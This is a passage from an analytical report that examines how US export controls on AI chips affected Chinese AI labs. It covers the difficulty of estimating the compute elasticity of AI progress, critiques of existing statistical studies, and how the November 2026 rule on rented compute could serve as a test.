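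Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, considers the parts of this question separately in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), and is most confident about chipmaking. Without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind, in 2019. Miller thinks it would probably have bought many more with state support and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. China's memory makers would also have done better, and Western chipmakers would have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down profits.

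Miller says the lack of hardware has "not really" hindered Chinese models, since they scored about as well as American models on standard tests in mid-2025. He thinks the controls may have made it harder to serve users at scale, but he is unsure because media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused.

Miller describes how chipmaking would have developed without the controls, but for models he relies on the actual gap between the US and China. A small gap shows that the controls did not stop Chinese labs from following closely. But if Allen is right that Chinese labs would otherwise have been ahead, the same small gap means the controls set them back a lot.

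Others think China would have ended up in much the same place without the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is hard to dispute by now, but it is a weaker claim, since controls can delay labs by a year without stopping them from advancing.

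Barath Harithas gives a reason why the best Chinese model might have been about as good with or without the controls. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, he estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips. He thought China could match that, and possibly keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected concentrating chips in one lab to fail in the long run, when a single model needs millions.

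A lab with barely enough chips to match an American training run would still be short of chips for experiments. The argument also depends on Beijing taking chips from competing companies and pooling them, as Harithas expects.

The accounts also differ in which controls they remove. Miller's account of chipmaking starts with a machine that SMIC did not get in 2019. Allen notes that Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC in 2019, a year before Nvidia's A100, and that Washington cut off Huawei's supply in 2020. If only the rules since October 2022 were removed, China would buy Nvidia's chips and still be short of its own, but if all the controls since 2018 were removed, it might need far fewer of Nvidia's. The calculations here remove only the rules since October 2022. Nvidia would then probably have supplied most of the extra compute, since Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers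 to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

### American labs as the comparison

Chinese and American labs were already diverging before October 2022, which weakens the comparison between them, though it is an obvious one because they build the same kinds of models. Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of leading language models, 49 developed in China and 60 elsewhere. Growth in the Chinese group slowed from October 2021, a year before the first chip controls. From October 2021 to January 2025, training compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in the Chinese group and 4.8 a year in the other group, which showed no such break.

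At those rates the gap in training compute widened by about two-thirds every year, including the year before the controls. A researcher who attributes all the widening since October 2022 to the controls will therefore overstate their effect on training runs. The timing of the break is uncertain. Under a slightly different statistical choice, it falls in April 2021, with growth of 3.5 times a year afterwards. Epoch AI's method also allowed only one break per group, so it would have missed a second slowdown caused by the October 2023 rule. Chinese labs might have recovered after ChatGPT if they had been able to buy H100s.

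American labs also received some of the chips that Chinese labs lost. Allen argued in the CSIS paper that since 2022 Nvidia had been able to sell every chip TSMC made for it. Each chip sold to China would therefore have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one.

The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) examines whether making H200s for China reduces American chip supply. New production for China does so if chips for both countries need the same manufacturing input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers. The institute judges it highly likely that all three conditions hold in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre capacity was three times what it could supply, and the main makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the year.

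Making H200s for China uses memory that could go into B200s for the United States. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's newer and much faster B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. According to the Institute for Progress, for every new H200 made for China, the United States forfeits 1.7 times that chip's processing power.

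The evidence that the controls gave American labs more chips is much weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made. In late 2025 it had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to newer chips. Keeping that stock out of China may have given American labs very little, unless they would have bought it at the price China was paying. This interference therefore varied from year to year with supply.

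If a researcher ignores the chips that the controls redirected from China to the United States, the estimated elasticity will be too high. Suppose that without the controls China would have had 30 units of compute and the United States 60, and that with them China has 15 and the United States 75. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the controls slow the Chinese labs to 71% of the pace they would have had and speed up the American labs by 12%. The Chinese labs' pace relative to the American labs is then 63% of what it would have been. A researcher who attributes that whole change to China's loss of half its compute will calculate an elasticity of 0.66.

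The remedy is to use the change in relative compute. China would have had half as much compute as the United States without the controls and had a fifth as much with them, a 2.5-fold drop, which gives the correct 0.5. But this requires estimating how many chips moved, as well as how many China lost.

### China before 2022

A researcher could extend China's own earlier trend instead of comparing it with other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* seems to support Allen here. In its data, China's share of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025. The leading machine in June 2021 was China's Sunway OceanLight, with 108,000 chips.

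The rise to 40% may not have been real, because the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Even if it was, much of the computing performance of that period was used for scientific work. Governments and universities, which used their machines mostly for that purpose, owned about 60% of the performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Chinese language models of the time also depended heavily on the state. GovAI, a British research institute, found that the Chinese government did far more than Western governments to organise such projects and paid for a lot of computing.

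Britain, Germany and Japan were once prominent in supercomputing and now play marginal roles in AI, though they faced no export controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this to companies taking over from governments, since the companies that dominated cloud computing and AI were mostly American. China may have lost part of its share in the same way. Public spending on research machines in 2021 is weak evidence of how much Alibaba or ByteDance would have spent on language models after ChatGPT.

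### Labs in unrestricted countries

Labs that could buy chips freely but started behind the United States might show what a follower does without controls. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the best-known example. Although Europe could buy chips freely, the AI supercomputers that the same researchers tracked in the European Union had computing power equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in March 2025, compared with 110,000 in China and 850,000 in the United States.

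China had more than twice as much compute as Europe despite the controls, plausibly because it has ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, each with a huge home market, its own data centres and thousands of engineers. The European Union has no equivalent. A comparison with Europe could therefore make the controls look helpful, because subtracting Mistral's progress from a Chinese lab's would measure the value of those advantages together with the harm from the controls. Mistral also began after the first controls, so it has no "before" period.

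Labs in the Gulf states had plenty of capital, but from October 2023 Nvidia needed licences to sell them its best chips as well. Every unrestricted lab competed for the same limited supply, so some chips that would otherwise have gone to China may have gone to Europe.

### Chinese firms with more chips and with fewer

Comparing Chinese firms with one another removes most differences between countries, but the chips went to the firms that could pay for them. Harithas counts about 790,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the October 2023 ban, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Those four companies also have more data and customers than any start-up. MiniMax and Zhipu are so much smaller that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI.

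A large firm's other advantages raise the estimated elasticity, as in the example of the richer lab that stockpiled chips, while a smaller firm's advantages lower it. Suppose a large firm has four times as many chips as a start-up and the true elasticity is 0.5, so its chips alone would make it twice as fast as the start-up. If the start-up's better researchers make it 1.5 times faster than its chips alone would, an analyst who looks only at chips will calculate an elasticity of 0.21.

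It is also hard to tell which lab is using which chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that start-ups rent computing power from domestic cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Moonshot, for example, advertised a job that involved buying cloud computing. Moonshot may therefore be using some of the chips in Alibaba's data centres for its research. A researcher who counts those chips as Alibaba's will overestimate what Moonshot achieves per chip.

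A useful test case would be a firm that acquired its chips for reasons unrelated to language models. High-Flyer comes closest, because it built up its A100s for a hedge fund and started DeepSeek afterwards. But the trading business also gave DeepSeek unusual engineers. High-frequency traders compete to act a few billionths of a second sooner, so they work obsessively to make their hardware faster, and leading American labs told CSIS that they recruit from such firms for this reason. Because DeepSeek's early chips and its skill at saving compute both came from the trading business, comparing it with a lab that had neither cannot separate their effects.

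### A synthetic China

When no single country is a good comparison, economists sometimes combine several. *Assessing the Impact of WTO Accession on China's Economic Growth* combines similar economies into a weighted average called "synthetic China", with weights chosen to make it resemble China's economy as closely as possible before China joined the World Trade Organization. The estimated effect of joining is the difference between real and synthetic China afterwards.

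A weighted mix of other countries can work as a comparison for economic growth because many countries have growing economies, but only the United States has an AI industry comparable to China's. In 2019 the United States had about 70% of AI supercomputer performance, China 20% and the rest of the world 10%. A mix of one-sixth United States and five-sixths rest of the world would match China's 20%. By early 2022 China's share had risen to about 40%, leaving 60% for the others. The same mix would have reached 40% only if the United States had 15% and the rest of the world 45%, which was far from the actual shares. Different weights could match China's share in 2022, but no single set of weights matches it in both years.

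Researchers normally test a synthetic control by applying the same method to each unaffected country and checking whether it finds equally large "effects" there. With five comparison countries, the affected country would show the largest effect one time in six even if the policy did nothing. China has only one comparable country, and that country received some of China's chips.

### How the disagreement affects the elasticity

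None of these comparisons gives a firm figure for how fast Chinese labs would have moved. The consequences for the compute elasticity are easy to calculate. If scarcity slowed progress by a factor s, and compute was r times lower than it would have been, then s = r^β, so

β = ln(s) ÷ ln(r)

The inputs in this table are illustrative. An s of 1.25 means the labs would have moved 1.25 times as fast without the controls, and an r of 4 means they would have had four times as much compute.

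| | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| s = 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| s = 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.58. A lab that lost 90% of its compute would keep 89% of its pace at the low end and 26% at the high end.

Better chip counts would still leave a wide range for β, because uncertainty about the labs' pace matters at least as much as uncertainty about their chips. If researchers knew that r was exactly 4, β could still be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.29, a fourfold range. If they knew that s was exactly 1.25 but did not know r, the range would be threefold.

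The accounts of a China without controls can be turned into values of s. Suppose that Chinese labs were seven months behind American labs in both October 2023 and October 2026. They then made 36 months' worth of American progress in those 36 months. To draw level by the end, they would have needed 43 months' worth, which makes s 43/36, or 1.19. To be seven months ahead, they would have needed 50 months' worth, which makes s 50/36, or 1.39.

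| Where Chinese labs would be without the controls | s | β if r = 2 | β if r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months behind, as now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level with American labs | 1.19 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Seven months ahead | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Even if Allen is right that China would lead without the controls, the elasticity of AI progress to compute could be low, provided the controls took away most of China's compute. In a close race, even a modest slowdown may be enough to change who leads.

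These figures leave out copying, so they understate the elasticity of the labs' own research. A lab that has caught up has little left to copy, so its own research would have to speed up by more than the table assumes.

The value of r also depends on which past share of AI supercomputers we assume China would have kept. If it had kept its 2019 share of 20%, instead of falling to 15%, r would be 1.33. If it had kept its early 2022 share of 40%, r would be 2.67. With s at 1.25, β would be 0.78 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

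The ratio of American to Chinese compute can't be used as r, since Chinese labs could probably not have afforded as much compute as American ones. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Setting r to 100 with the same s would give a β of 0.05.

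### Greenblatt's guess

Some researchers estimate the effect of lost compute without using evidence from China. In the LessWrong discussion of *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said he would expect algorithmic progress to go about half as fast at a lab that kept the same researchers but lost four-fifths of its compute. That implies a β of 0.43, towards the top of the illustrative range.

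The figure comes from an assumed formula, not from measurements of labs that lost chips. Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. He gives researcher speed and compute a power of 0.5 each, so a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. He also mentions a power of 0.43 for compute, which gives a twofold slowdown. He derived that power from survey answers collected for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

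Astral Codex Ten's *AI 2027* says the survey asked researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same compute. If the 0.43 comes from that question, it concerns extra labour. Using the answers to estimate the effect of losing compute depends on how labour and compute combine, which is the question at issue.

Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas form assumes that the elasticity of substitution between people and compute is exactly one. That value lies between the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained from data on American labs and DeepSeek, which were 2.58 and roughly zero. The data were not enough to choose between them. With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weights on the two inputs, the fivefold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of about 1.8. If people could not replace compute at all, it would slow progress by a factor of five.

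The effect of losing compute also likely depends on scale. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, the article Greenblatt was answering, argues that some of the best new methods show their value only in large runs. It estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, brought a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later refinement, brought no saving in training. A lab that can run only small tests might therefore discard a method as valuable as the transformer. A Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed exponent can't represent this dependence on scale.

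If the 0.43 exponent is right, Chinese labs would have slowed by a factor of 1.35 if they lost half their compute, and by a factor of 2.4 if they lost seven-eighths. If the controls slowed them by no more than 1.5 times, the same exponent implies that they lost no more than about 61% of their compute. The comparison is loose, because Greenblatt's figure covers only better algorithms, and a lab with fewer chips also trains smaller models.

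Greenblatt's guess doesn't conflict with the forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues, which concern slower growth in compute and not a single cut.

Greenblatt expects the same fivefold cut to slow algorithmic progress by about 3.5 times once AI systems do all the research, because the researchers would then need chips to run. That corresponds to a β of 0.78. If he is right, an elasticity estimated from the Chinese record, in which people did most of the research, would be too low for forecasting a period when AI does it.

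## Statistical studies so far, and the November 2026 rule as a test

Economists have begun to apply difference-in-differences to the export controls. Nobody has published each lab's compute, so they have studied outcomes that are easier to count, such as copied code and patents. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute may allow a better test, because some Chinese labs depend on rented chips much more than others.

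### Copied code around four policy dates

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer who wants to use or change someone else's project (a "repository") can make a personal copy, known as a fork. Jin and colleagues counted forks in the five weeks before and after four American decisions:

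- 9 August 2022: the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports chipmaking in the United States.
- 7 October 2022: the first AI chip controls.
- 17 October 2023: the extension of those controls to weaker chips.
- 2 December 2024: the revision that covered high-bandwidth memory.

They divided the forks by country and by whether the repository concerned large language models (LLMs), and then calculated a triple difference:

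triple difference = (China's change in LLM forks − US change in LLM forks) − (China's change in other forks − US change in other forks)

The first bracket removes changes that affect programmers in both countries equally. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes in Chinese programming as a whole, provided they affect LLM forks and other forks by the same amount.

Across the four dates, forks of LLM repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks. It is an ordinary difference-in-differences, because it leaves out the non-LLM repositories. Jin and colleagues plot the triple difference week by week but do not reduce it to one number. They report that the two countries diverged most around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if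 Chinese programmers were reacting to those rules.

GitHub's records do not give a country for each fork, so the researchers inferred it from the time of day. They assigned forks made in hours 0 through 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If they used GitHub's own timestamps, which are in Coordinated Universal Time, the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also cover the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

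China is assigned 18 hours and the United States six, so if forking rose equally in every hour, the Chinese figure would rise three times as much as the American one. The two reported rises add up to 0.155, so an even rise would give 0.116 for China and 0.039 for the United States. That difference of 0.078 is three-fifths of the reported one and would appear without any special reaction in China. Subtracting the non-LLM forks would not remove this error if interest in LLMs was growing faster than interest in other software.

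Holidays also distort the comparison, because the study measures every change from the week before each decision. The week before 7 October 2022 fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, which runs from 1 to 7 October, so Chinese forks would probably have risen afterwards anyway as people went back to work. The week before 2 December 2024 included Thanksgiving, which has the same effect on the American figures. The triple difference should remove much of this distortion, so it deserves more weight than the 0.131.

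Two of the windows also overlap. The five weeks after the CHIPS Act end on 13 September 2022, and the five weeks before the October rule begin on 2 September, so for 11 days the same forks count both as a reaction to the first decision and as normal behaviour before the second. DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024, inside the last window, gave programmers a good reason to copy LLM code regardless of what BIS had done. The four dates also leave out the most abrupt loss of chips in the sequence, when the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

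The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Jin and colleagues account for the correlation between a repository's fork counts from week to week. But all the repositories share the same four policy dates, and a single popular model could raise forks of thousands of them at once. Repeating the calculation for many dates without policy news would show how often a gap of 0.131 arises by chance.

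Even a flawless estimate would reveal little about compute scarcity. Chinese labs still had their old chips five weeks after each rule, so programmers were reacting to news rather than a shortage. Making a fork takes seconds, and the number of forks does not measure what a model can do. Jin and colleagues describe the rise as "associated with" American policy and do not claim that the controls caused it.

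There is some evidence that open models improve after release. Among 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, outside developers' best adaptations often matched or beat the official releases. If scarcity pushed Chinese labs to publish their weights, they may have gained improvements made on other people's chips. However, the adaptations' advantage shrank as models grew, so it matters least at the frontier.

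The study also finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers increased their output, relative to Americans, of papers on methods that save compute, such as compressing models. The researchers interpret this as a change in emphasis, but they count contributions to papers without dividing by each country's total. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 contributions a quarter, of which 100 are about efficiency. If China's total then triples, America's doubles and a tenth of each is still about efficiency, China gains a lead of 100 although neither country has changed its emphasis. This is a serious problem because the paper itself documents how fast China's total AI output grew. The researchers also count each author separately, so a paper with 20 Chinese authors adds 20 contributions to China's count. The share of each country's AI papers that concern efficiency would be a better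 measure.

### Patents, productivity and profits

Older research on companies covers longer periods. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used US and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated, or "decoupled". They found that the technologies mostly became more integrated over the first two decades of this century.

Where decoupling did increase, Chinese firms applied for more patents in the short term but had lower productivity and market value after two to three years, according to *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI. American firms' innovation did not detectably change, and their value fell about half as much. Han and colleagues call the Chinese pattern "reinventing the wheel" because firms spend money developing technology they could previously have bought.

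This finding fits the idea that scarcity can make engineers more inventive and still leave their companies worse off. The apparent effect also depends on timing, since a researcher who counted patents after one year would see a benefit and one who measured productivity after three would see harm. But the work covers many industries and mostly the years before the AI chip controls, so its estimates do not apply to AI labs.

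Some economists have studied firms on the US Entity List. In a summary, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report that sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese firms and their customers, but that the targets' suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. The same could happen in AI, where a ban on Nvidia's chips hurts Chinese labs but brings Huawei customers and experience.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, compared publicly traded Chinese companies between 2017 and 2022. The US government added firms to the Entity List in different years, so the researchers could use a staggered design, which the chip controls do not allow. Firms applied for significantly more patents and spent more on research after they were added, mainly where competition was intense and production costs were high. Other research on the same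 list has found that both the number and the quality of patents fell. This disagreement is a bad sign for studies of the chip controls, which have many fewer treated firms and a weaker design.

In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues find that export controls also hurt American suppliers, which lost $130 billion in market value, along with profits, jobs and bank lending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of recent controls on innovation. Both studies cover companies that make or sell technology, but an AI lab that buys chips might gain from the same controls because it no longer competes with Chinese buyers.

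### What the November 2026 rule restricts

BIS (2026) released its rule on rented compute on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule adds a licence requirement for anyone who supplies advanced chips knowing that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same score, for a total of 2.7 times the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several sites, because BIS adds up the compute in data centres that share workloads.

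The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if nobody planned this when the chips arrived. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers. Jones Day adds that a licence is needed when someone else uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies.

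BIS allowed several exceptions and delays:

- Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Chips already on their way on 19 November can still arrive under the old rules until 21 December, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains.
- Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content without generating it, needs no licence under the new requirement.
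- The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The legal starting date is less clear than the text suggests. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that much of this renting has been illegal since October 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity"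 headquartered in China, and that BIS now interprets those words to include chips whose computing power such a company rents.

November 2026 is still the better starting date for a researcher, because Chinese firms rented compute openly for three years and the unenforced ban took none away. But the claim could make the rule affect them sooner, since data centres that fear punishment for past deals may drop Chinese customers before the February deadline.

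The November 2026 rule is a better test than the earlier rounds in one respect, because its timing probably depended less on Chinese labs' progress. In 2023 and perhaps in April 2025, officials tightened the controls because Chinese labs were getting better chips or building better models. The 2026 rule followed a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk describes the rule as long delayed, so its exact date probably had little to do with how Chinese labs were performing that month. The timing is not completely independent of their results, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had alarmed policymakers in July.

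### Months of compute delay

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese firms will have a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. If they reach some level in June instead of March, the delay is three months. ChinaTalk's model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, whether Chinese firms own or rent them, because training frontier models requires large clusters.

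For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the model predicts a delay of slightly more than one month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of that compute would therefore delay China by a little over five months, and stopping 80% would delay it by more than eight.

A simple calculation suggests that this is plausible. If compute would have grown by a factor of g each year, a delay of D months corresponds to a loss of

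share of compute lost = 1 − g^(−D/12)

Rented chips make up about a third of the compute Chinese labs can use for frontier training. If China's compute would otherwise have doubled every year, losing a third of the total would set the labs back seven months. ChinaTalk's rate implies a delay of more than ten months if the rule stops all renting, which would fit if rented chips had grown to about 44% of the total by 2028. That growth is plausible, since Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress expected the rented share of all Chinese compute to rise from a quarter to a third during 2027 alone.

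ChinaTalk stresses that it models compute, not capability. It says its biggest unknown is how much renting the rule will stop, which depends on the rule's legal scope, how many licences BIS approves and how many data centres evade it. These three factors explain about half of the spread in the model's results.

The effect on Chinese models as a whole may be too small to see. If the rule stops half of the rented compute, it would delay the growth of China's compute by five months. That would leave China with 25% less compute, assuming its compute would otherwise have doubled each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, Chinese labs would then advance at 87% of their normal pace and lose 1.6 months of progress a year. With an elasticity of 0.2, they would lose 0.7 months. Epoch AI's measure of the national capability lag ranged from 4 to 14 months within three years, so a year or two of data on that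 lag would not be enough to tell these two cases apart reliably.

### Comparing labs by exposure

Individual labs could lose much more or much less than the average. When a policy takes effect for everyone on the same date but affects some more than others, economists often measure each unit's exposure beforehand and check whether the most exposed units changed the most. Here, exposure is the share of a lab's compute that it rented abroad before the rule.

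In words, a lab's pace depends on its own usual pace, on whatever is happening to all Chinese labs at the time, on how much compute the rule took from it, and on luck. In symbols,

ln(pace of lab i in period t) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × ln(1 − p × Eᵢ) × Afterₜ + εᵢₜ

- αᵢ is lab i's usual pace, which reflects its size and the skill of its researchers.
- δₜ is everything that affects all Chinese labs equally in period t, such as a change in Beijing's import policy.
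- Eᵢ is lab i's exposure, and p is the share of rented compute that the rule stops.
- Afterₜ is 1 once the rule has taken effect and 0 before.
- εᵢₜ is everything else, including luck.
- β is the compute elasticity.

The equation assumes that all the labs' compute would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

This design is attractive because it needs no American comparison group. Anything that affected every Chinese lab alike, such as a weak software market, a Chinese holiday or a new American model to copy, would be part of δₜ. A researcher who does not know p can still estimate the effect of exposure on pace, but that effect is roughly β multiplied by p, so the estimate cannot separate the two.

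In a hypothetical example, lab A rents 60% of its compute and lab B rents 10%. The true elasticity is 0.5, and the researcher assumes that the rule stopped 80% of renting. The table shows what happens if the rule actually stopped less or more.

| Renting the rule actually stopped | Compute A keeps | Compute B keeps | A's pace relative to B's, compared with before | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
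| 30% | 82% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 52% | 92% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

If enforcement is weak and the researcher does not know it, compute will seem hardly to matter.

### Which labs depend on rented chips

Nobody has published how exposed each lab is, and the evidence conflicts. Paul Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas data centres, which would put them in the exposed group. DeepSeek has been training its V5 model on Huawei's chips, which would put it in the less exposed group. But Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek may therefore have been more exposed than it looks, unless its chips were smuggled.

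Alibaba may be less exposed than Triolo's remark suggests. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. ByteDance probably rents the most compute, but it could try to keep much of it under the exemption for recommender systems, since it runs TikTok. ChinaTalk considers this exemption one of the main ways BIS could weaken the rule.

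| Lab | Reason to expect a large loss | Reason to expect a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Relies heavily on overseas data centres | Can rent from Chinese cloud companies, at a price |
| Alibaba | Relies heavily on overseas data centres | Has its own chips, data centres and stockpile |
| ByteDance | Probably the main customer of the largest Malaysian sites | May qualify for the recommender exemption |
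| DeepSeek | Reportedly trained its latest model on Blackwell chips | Is training V5 on Huawei chips |
| MiniMax | Reportedly trained its latest model on Blackwell chips | Can rent from Chinese cloud companies, at a price |
| Z.ai | Cannot afford a large stockpile | Has worked with Huawei on training systems |

The rule could produce better data. Data centres that want to keep their Chinese customers had to apply for licences by February, and suppliers must now record who those customers are. Officials could therefore work out Eᵢ for most of the labs in the table, although they may not share the results.

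### What else changed in the same weeks

The crackdown on distillation is the most serious confounder, because American labs were already working to block distillation when the rule took effect. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and the crackdown together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Moonshot could suffer from both, since it relies heavily on overseas chips and both Anthropic and OpenAI have linked it to distillation. If Moonshot slows down, either could be the reason. Controlling for distillation in a regression would not help much unless some labs lost access to overseas chips but could still distill, or the reverse.

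Lin reports that Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the broadcaster VOA that losing distillation and losing rented compute would affect different stages of model development. He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because updates depend on post-training. He expects the loss of rented compute mainly to affect new flagship models, which need a very large initial training run called pre-training. A researcher could therefore compare the timing of updates and flagships at the same lab. If Moonshot's updates arrive on time and its next flagship is late, lost compute is the more likely cause of the delay.

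Chinese labs also compete with one another for chips, so the less exposed labs may suffer too. Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho told The Straits Times that he expects a fierce fight for computing power inside China. SMIC already runs at 98% of capacity there, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. Start-ups like Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their larger rivals. Suppose that A and B in the earlier example each started with 100 units, and A then rents 10 units from B to replace some of its loss. A ends up with 62 units and B with 82. A researcher who calculated their compute from exposure alone would estimate an elasticity of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5.

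The rule also closed a route by which Chinese companies were getting AI chips manufactured abroad. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments of chips to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. A company that rented no compute could therefore have lost chips on the same day.

Part of the treatment began before the rule took effect. Oracle had agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years but cancelled in early November, after American officials expressed concern. Meanwhile, other Chinese companies were hurrying to secure capacity overseas. A lab that rented extra capacity in October would seem to slow down more sharply after the rule, as would a lab that bought chips early. The firms with the largest stockpiles, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are also among the biggest renters, so they can use those stockpiles to delay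 the slowdown.

It is unclear how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that it would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". ChinaTalk is less sure, because President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule came out. BIS will judge licence applications case by case and has not published its criteria. If it approves licences for weaker labs and refuses them for stronger ones, how much compute each lab loses will again depend on its results. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent compute in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China, though industry insiders doubt that they can find clusters large enough to train new models.

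There are also very few labs. Suppose Moonshot and Alibaba really were the most exposed of the six in the table. If the rule had no effect, they would still be the slowest pair one time in 15, or 6.7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two labs from six. Even a perfect result would therefore miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Measuring each lab's exact exposure and pace would help, but six labs that each release one or two major models a year will not produce much data quickly.

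### Predictions and the first signs

Several people have predicted what the rule will do, which makes it easier to test than the earlier rounds.

| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A person familiar with Z.ai's plans | GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| A person familiar with Moonshot | Major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year, if it loses all its overseas compute |
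| Martin Lau, president of Tencent | The next Hunyuan generation could take longer, and the rule "sets everyone back in China" |
| Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba | The company could scale back its long-term target for data centres |
| Kyle Chan of Brookings | The performance gap with the United States will widen in the near term |
| ChinaTalk | Slightly more than one month of compute delay by the end of 2028 for every ten points of renting stopped |

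Lau and Wu were speaking to investors, who dislike delays, so they had little reason to exaggerate them. But Lau's remark is a problem for the exposure design. If the rule set everyone back equally, the whole effect would be part of δₜ, and a comparison between Chinese labs would not detect it.

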